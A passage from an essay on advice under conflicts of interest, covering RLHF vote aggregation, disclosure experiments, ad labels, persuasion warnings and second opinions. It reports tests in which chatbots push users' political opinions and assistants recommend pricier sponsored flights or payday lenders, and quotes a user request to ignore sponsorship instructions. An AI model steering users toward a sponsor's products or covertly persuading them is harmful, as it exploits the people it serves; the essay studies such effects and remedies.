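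Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, comes close to this rule if labelers answer consistently and the questions in training resemble those in use. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, by contrast, cites earlier work showing that labelers in ordinary RLHF can gain by misreporting. The results probably differ because of how the developer uses the votes. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the system gives each of two replies about as often as labelers chose it. If the system instead always gives the highest-scoring of many replies, a labeler can help her favourite by voting against its strongest rival.

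Even a strategyproof rule doesn't limit who takes part. If a company places ten of its employees among a hundred labelers, the random rule lets them decide a tenth of the answers even if they all answer honestly.

Developers could also reward honesty over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting each worker's influence from round to round, which avoids paying for every truthful answer.

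*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) extends the idea to the texts that an AI system reads. The system estimates how reliable each source is, and a source with a higher estimate is more likely to appear in the summary. If that likelihood rises linearly with the estimate, a source does best by reporting truthfully. This should work for a source that mainly wants to appear, but a seller also cares what the summary leads people to buy. Suppose a seller who tells the truth appears in 80% of summaries and earns 1 euro per appearance, while a seller who lies appears in 50% and earns 2 euros per appearance. Lying then earns an average of 1 euro per summary, compared with 0.80 euros for telling the truth.

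## Disclosure, warnings and second opinions

A developer can choose a rule that gives its labelers no reason to lie, but a shopper can't change how her adviser is paid. Someone else can tell her about his commission or warn her about his motives, and she can ask him a different question or consult another adviser. Each of these steps removes a different unknown from her calculation, and he may change what he says in response.

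### What disclosure can restore

Disclosure means telling the listener about the speaker's stake. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe disclosure as the one constant in policies on conflicts of interest.

How much disclosing an adviser's bias helps a shopper depends on whether his message still contains the information she needs. If he adds 50 euros to every estimate, a shopper who learns this can subtract 50 and recover the exact figure. If he says "buy" about every product, she learns to ignore him but still doesn't know which products are good.

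Suppose again that half of all advisers are honest and the rest always say "buy", and that half of all products are good. A good product is worth 200 euros to the shopper and a bad one costs her 300, so she buys only if the product is at least 60% likely to be good.

| Situation | Her average gain per product |
|---|---|
| She cannot tell which advisers are honest | 25 euros |
| Every adviser discloses his stake | 50 euros |
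| Every adviser is honest | 100 euros |

Without disclosure, each "buy" recommendation raises the buyer's probability that the product is good to 67%, so she buys, and a third of her purchases are bad. With disclosure, she follows only the honest advisers. She avoids the bad purchases but also misses the good products that interested advisers recommended, so she still gains only half as much as she would if every adviser were honest.

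This calculation assumes that advisers say the same things after disclosure as before, and that knowing the stake tells her how to correct for it. On the exaggeration ladder, the adviser adds k · b to the right amount, where b is his bias and k is his level. Disclosure reveals at most b, so she still has to guess k, which may rise once he expects her to discount his figure.

### Advisers who exaggerated more

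Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Listeners saw the jar for about ten seconds from a short distance, read an adviser's suggestion, and estimated the value of the coins.

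Listeners earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the listener's estimate was too high. In one condition, listeners received a note in large bold type about this conflict of interest. The table shows averages.

| | Shared interest, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
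| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Listener's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Suggestions rose by $4, while the gap between the suggestion and the listener's estimate grew by only about $2.50, a change that was not statistically significant. Listeners made significantly larger errors, and the fall in their earnings just missed the usual threshold for significance.

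Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a stake. They may expect listeners to discount their advice, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The model represents the first as a higher level of recursion and the second as lower benevolence (λ). A listener who learns about the stake but keeps her old estimates of the adviser's recursion level and benevolence will correct too little.

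But whether listeners corrected too little depends on what their estimates are compared with. The jars' true average value was $18.16, almost exactly the listeners' average estimate after disclosure. Even advisers with no conflict of interest undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The listeners' errors still grew with disclosure, partly because their estimates were more scattered. The average error, measured against what impartial advisers thought the jars were worth, rose from $4.52 to $6.20.

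A follow-up with 261 people avoided this problem by using the sale prices of local houses, which participants judged fairly well. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it, compared with about $204,500 from advisers who shared the listener's interest. Conflicted advisers therefore exaggerated more with disclosure again, although each listener now kept the same adviser for four rounds.

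Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers a stronger reason to be honest. Advisers estimated the value of two jars and earned 50 cents if a client chose jar A. But they also earned 75 cents whenever a client chose them as an adviser, and clients could see each adviser's star ratings from earlier clients. They found little evidence of bias without disclosure, but when there was disclosure, advisers favoured jar A in a way that clients found hard to detect. The experiment had only 72 participants, in six sessions.

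### When known incentives improve advice

In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations, when listeners could punish bad advice, or when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) review these studies in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and object that they made lies unrealistically easy to identify. For instance, advisers often knew a narrow range that contained the truth, so any advice outside it was clearly a lie. By contrast, a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug can usually say, and may believe, that it was the right choice.

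Cain co-wrote the original experiments and so isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the objection against their designs. The objection may apply less to chatbots, because an auditor can test the same chatbot with and without a sponsor.

Chung and Harbaugh's experiment also supports disclosure, because both biased and unbiased advisers made fewer false recommendations when clients knew their motives. Clients in that experiment discounted advice too much when they knew the adviser was biased, whereas Cain and colleagues concluded that their listeners discounted it too little.

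Part of the difference may come from the form of the advice, since an adviser who can say only "A" or "B" can't respond to scepticism by exaggerating more, but the experiments also differed in many other ways. Chung and Harbaugh add that firms may change the incentives once they have to disclose them.

Disclosure can also change what speakers do even if listeners ignore it. Deck and Tracy cite a study in which patients who learned about their doctors' payments from industry were no less likely to attend appointments and trusted their doctors as much as before. But Deck and Tracy also cite evidence that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions of both branded and generic drugs fell, so it isn't clear that patients got better treatment.

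A listener may follow advice even when disclosure has made her trust it less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The Burden of Disclosure*) found in six experiments that disclosure could lower trust in advice but increase the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to serve the adviser's interest. According to Cain and Banker, the pressure weakens when people can decide out of the adviser's sight. Chatbot users may therefore feel less pressure, though these experiments don't show that.

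### Labels on AI answers

In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels helped participants identify the promoted books but only slightly reduced the share who chose one. A user who sees a label learns that a stake exists, but not how much it affected the answer.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define that effect as a difference between two probabilities:

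influence = P(product recommended | commercial intervention) − P(product recommended | no intervention)

If a chatbot would recommend a laptop to 20% of users when it has no sponsor and to 60% when it has one, the sponsor's influence is 40 percentage points. A user sees only one answer, so she can't calculate either recommendation rate.

Qiu and Mei distinguish four kinds of influence: naming a product, framing the information, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping her long-term preferences. A company can label a named product much more easily than an unenthusiastic description of a rival or a warning that the chatbot left out. They report that the major systems that carried ads in May 2026 labelled them and kept them separate from the generated answer. This makes the most visible kind of influence easier to discount, but doesn't help with the other three.

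### Warnings about motives

A general warning gives the listener no facts about a particular adviser. It changes her prior belief about his motives. If q is the probability that he is honest, then after he says "buy" in the two-type example

P(good | "buy") = 1 / (2 − q)

A warning that lowers q from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces her belief that the product is good from 0.91 to 0.67. The reduction is the same whether or not this adviser is honest, so the warning protects her from interested advisers but also makes her learn less from honest ones.

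In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning about language models on 3,208 Americans. Each participant talked to a chatbot instructed to change their opinion on a political issue. Before the conversation, some read that language models can have motives other than accuracy and may present information selectively.

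In one study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 topics with Grok 4.5. Some of those who read the warning in that study also learned which way the chatbot would push them. The table shows how much each warning reduced the change in opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Warning | Reduction in points | 95% confidence interval |
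|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| 15 topics | General | 3.2 | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| 15 topics | General, with the direction named | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

Combining both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced opinion change by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. The figure is probably less certain than that interval suggests, because it depends partly on how they combined the results. When they used points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned participants moved on average. The two methods weight the studies and topics differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

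Naming the direction made no detectable difference. A listener needs to know which way a speaker leans to correct for selected evidence, but in a conversation this probably becomes obvious once the chatbot starts to argue. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Cain's dissertation describes an earlier test in which neither kind of warning had a significant effect. Before giving their own answers, 112 students considered a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low, such as 422 million for the population of the United States. Some read that its source was trying to push their answer in a particular direction, and others that the source might be trying to push it in either direction. A student who doesn't know the population may have no idea how far to adjust, whereas someone in a political discussion can rely on the opinion she already had.

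Orchinik and Rand also asked participants how much they trusted generative AI in general. Warnings lowered this trust by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. But every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the results can't show whether warned users also learn less from accurate, impartial answers, a question Orchinik and Rand leave to future research. It is also hard to say how much people should have changed their minds on contested political questions, so warnings that halved the change may have reduced it too much or too little. The paper has not yet undergone peer review.

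### Changing the question

A listener can also limit the speaker's choice of what to say. In the example with three test reports, a shopper who sees only the seller's best report and finds it strong gives the laptop a 64% chance of being good. If she asks for all three and the other two are contrary, her estimate falls to 22%.

Maier and colleagues tried this when they repeated the sponsored flight test. They added one of four short requests to the user's message and measured how often the assistant still recommended the expensive sponsored flight.

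| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

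The request for a table reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 in the open models. But the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone lowered the rate to 2.4%. Most of the effect may therefore come from giving the assistant a rule for choosing. The request to act as an independent adviser included no such rule and was much less effective.

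The absolute rates also depend on which language model classified the replies. When no request was added, the rate for the open models was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three judges classified the same replies. Averaged over the four requests, the judges' rates differed by less than 5 percentage points, so the finding that the requests worked is more reliable than the exact factor of 47.

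The remedy was easy to apply in this test because the user's message already listed both flights, their schedules were similar, and price was the main difference. A real booking assistant usually decides which flights to list and could leave out a cheap one. Picking the cheapest option is also a poor way to choose a doctor or a laptop. An operator who expects the request could give the assistant firmer instructions than the test's mild suggestion.

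Maier and colleagues don't expect such requests to protect users in financial trouble. When the researchers repeated the test with payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 96%. Someone in distress may be unable to compare options, or may not think to ask for a table.

### A second adviser

A second opinion helps only if the same motive doesn't explain both messages. The shopper in the earlier example gains 200 euros from a good product and loses 300 on a bad one. If she asks two chatbots from the same operator, which are either both honest or both interested, the second "buy" leaves her probability that the product is good at 67%, because whenever one chatbot says "buy", the other does too.

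| Second adviser | P(good) after two "buys" | Her average gain per product |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25 euros |
| Has the same motive as the first | 0.67 | 25 euros |
| Honest, or works for a rival and always says "don't buy" | 1.00 | 50 euros |
| Honest, or always says "buy", independently of the first | 0.80 | 63 euros |

If the second adviser may work for a rival, two "buys" prove that the product is good, because a rival's adviser would never say "buy". But if the second adviser says "don't buy" after the first says "buy", the buyer is back at even odds that the product is good. A separate adviser who might have the same kind of stake as the first helps her slightly more on average, because there is a three in four chance that at least one of the two is honest. This advantage disappears if both advisers are certain to earn a commission, since both then say "buy" about everything.

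Advisers with opposed stakes help most when they have to prove what they say. Suppose again that some laptops have certificates of their grade and the shopper can't tell which. A seller who is the only adviser keeps quiet about low grades. A rival with a copy of the certificate would show exactly those grades, so the shopper learns the grade of every laptop that has a certificate. Neither adviser has to be honest for this to work, but both must have access to the certificate, and the shopper has to hear from both.

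Even chatbots from different companies may be less independent than they look, if they rely on the same sources.

### Advisers who expect a second opinion

An adviser may also change his message because he expects the listener to check it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an institutional adviser, such as a bank or an employer's software, whose clients sometimes also consult a personal AI assistant. The adviser can predict the assistant's answer by asking it the same question, but doesn't know whether a particular client will consult it.

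Write a₀ for what the client would do after hearing only the adviser, v for the assistant's answer, and t for the weight she gives the assistant relative to everything else. If she consults it, her action is

a₁ = (a₀ + t · v) / (1 + t)

The adviser wants her action to be as close as possible to his target r. If she consults the assistant with probability p, he chooses his message to minimise

(1 − p)(a₀ − r)² + p(a₁ − r)²

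and his smallest possible average loss is

L = p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] · (r − v)²

Suppose the adviser wants the shopper to spend 800 euros on a laptop, and the assistant says 700. She does what the adviser says if she hears only him, and takes the average if she hears both (t = 1).

| Chance that she asks the assistant | Adviser says | She spends without asking it | She spends after asking it | Adviser's typical miss |
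|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 | – | 0 |
| 1/4 | 808 | 808 | 754 | 24 |
| 2/3 | 833 | 833 | 767 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 869 | 869 | 785 | 26 |
| 1 | 900 | – | 800 | 0 |

(The typical miss is the square root of his average loss.)

The more often clients consult the assistant, the more the adviser exaggerates to offset its effect. His loss is greatest when they consult it at an intermediate rate, here p = 2/3, because his one message has to suit both clients who ask the assistant and clients who don't. In general, his loss peaks at p = 1 − 1/(t + 2).

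The adviser's loss differs from the client's. Suppose the assistant is right that 700 euros is best for the client. If two-thirds of clients consult it, they overspend by 67 euros instead of 100, but the rest overspend by 133. If everybody consults it, everybody overspends by 100, as they would without the assistant. But if the adviser's target is right and the assistant is wrong, his exaggeration helps the clients who consult the assistant.

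This theoretical result assumes that clients take the adviser's message as an honest estimate, however far he moves it. A vigilant client who heard 900 from him and 700 from the assistant might suspect what he was doing. To offset the assistant's influence precisely, the adviser also needs to know how often clients consult it and how much they trust it.

### Calibrated trust

In these models, a listener's trust is calibrated if each message multiplies her odds by its likelihood ratio under the best available account of the speaker. That account includes what he gains, how much he knows, what else he could have said, and how he expects her to respond. To be calibrated, she may need to trust him more or less than she does now.

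When the listener is unsure which kind of speaker she is hearing, she should average the probabilities of the message across the kinds before she takes the ratio. In the first example, the chatbot without a commission recommended a laptop 80% of the time when it was suitable and 20% of the time when it was not. The chatbot on commission did so 95% and 60% of the time. If she thinks each kind is equally likely, the averages are 87.5% and 40%, so the ratio is 2.2. Averaging the two chatbots' ratios instead would give 2.8, which is too high because the chatbot on commission produces more of the recommendations she hears.

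If she starts at even odds, a likelihood ratio of 2.2 raises her probability that the laptop suits her to 69%, just above the 67% at which she should buy. If she then learns from a label that this chatbot earns a commission, her probability falls to 61% and she should keep looking.

She can test her calibration by checking whether about 69% of the laptops she buys at that level of confidence suit her. Few people buy enough laptops for that, so most would have to rely on published tests.
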